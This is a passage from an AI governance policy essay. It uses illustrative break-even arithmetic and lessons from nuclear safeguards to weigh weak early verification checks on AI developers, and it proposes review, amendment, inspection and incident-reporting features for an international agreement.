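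These points reduce the value of the strong regime that weak early checks are supposed to help bring about, but they don't eliminate it. Brundage expects wide agreement on some minimum standards, and rivals who could check one another's compliance would have less reason to cut corners.

### A break-even example

The arguments above pull in different directions, and simple arithmetic can show how they combine. The numbers here are purely illustrative.

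Suppose that a strong regime would be worth 100. A weak start costs 3 in money, staff time and political effort, and false assurance costs another 4 on average. Then

net value = 100 × change in the chance of a strong regime − 3 − 4.

| Change in the chance of a strong regime | Net value |
|---|---|
| Up 10 percentage points | +3 |
| Up 7 points | 0 |
| Up 5 points | −2 |
| No change | −7 |
| Down 5 points | −12 |

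The weak start is worthwhile only if it raises the chance by more than 7 percentage points.

If a weak start displaces a stronger agreement, that loss adds to its other drawbacks. Suppose nobody knows whether a weak start would raise the chance of a stronger agreement by 10 percentage points or lower it by 5. To expect the gain to outweigh the drawbacks, supporters would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that it would raise the chance. Uncertainty about the direction of the effect therefore matters a great deal, and the nuclear record contains examples of weak starts that helped and weak starts that hurt.

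The threshold depends on the other numbers. If careful reporting cut the harm from false assurance from 4 to 1, the chance of a strong regime would have to rise by only 4 percentage points. If the limits that Brundage describes made a strong regime worth only 50, the chance would have to rise by 14 points. Research on tools, without any obligation to follow unproven procedures, might cost the same 3 and create almost no false assurance, so a rise of 3 points would be enough.

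The example leaves out any immediate benefit from weak checks. If procedural checks caught careless developers and this was worth 2, the threshold would fall from 7 points to 5. The example also ignores timing. A strong regime that began after the most dangerous period would be worth much less than 100, however likely it was.

### Features that would help a weak start to grow

The design of a weak regime can change these odds, and the nuclear record suggests several features worth copying.

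Agreements on AI checks could include a scheduled review, like the one in the 1961 safeguards rules, though probably every six to twelve months. Reviews would work better if a required test lapsed unless someone showed that it still predicted anything, and a limit on access lapsed unless the parties renewed it. The parties would then have to argue for keeping a weak rule, rather than for changing it, as they do under most treaties.

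Reviews achieve little if each party must accept every correction separately, as with the small quantities protocol. An AI agreement could list its tests in a technical annex that a majority can amend, and keep only the main duties in the treaty. It could also set the date of a stronger stage in advance, as the AI Act did.

Inspectors also need a right to try new methods. Nuclear examples include the practice rights in the 1990 testing protocol and the clause that later allowed environmental sampling. An AI agreement could set aside part of every inspection for experimental tests, including secret ones, and for a trial period bar anyone from using the results to accuse a developer. Developers would then have less reason to fear a method that might raise false alarms.

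Others can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. After its July incident, UK AISI published what had gone wrong and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then described the changes it had made before resuming most of its tests, so that others could learn from them. A verification body should have the same freedom to report that one of its methods has failed. A developer could still remove trade secrets from the report, but it should not have the kind of veto that Anthropic had over METR's review.

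Finally, parties could agree in advance what happens after a serious incident. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for unusual computing could also cover such incidents, so that investigators would get the relevant logs without waiting for the company to invite them. The parties could then learn from small crises before a large one.

Parties often accept a weak check because they expect it to stay weak, so these features could deter some from joining. The United States or China, for example, might refuse an agreement that tightens by default. Negotiators could let each party leave at any review, provided it gives public notice and preserves its records. Some would leave, as Iran did when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, but the others would know when a party had left and could ask for its records later.
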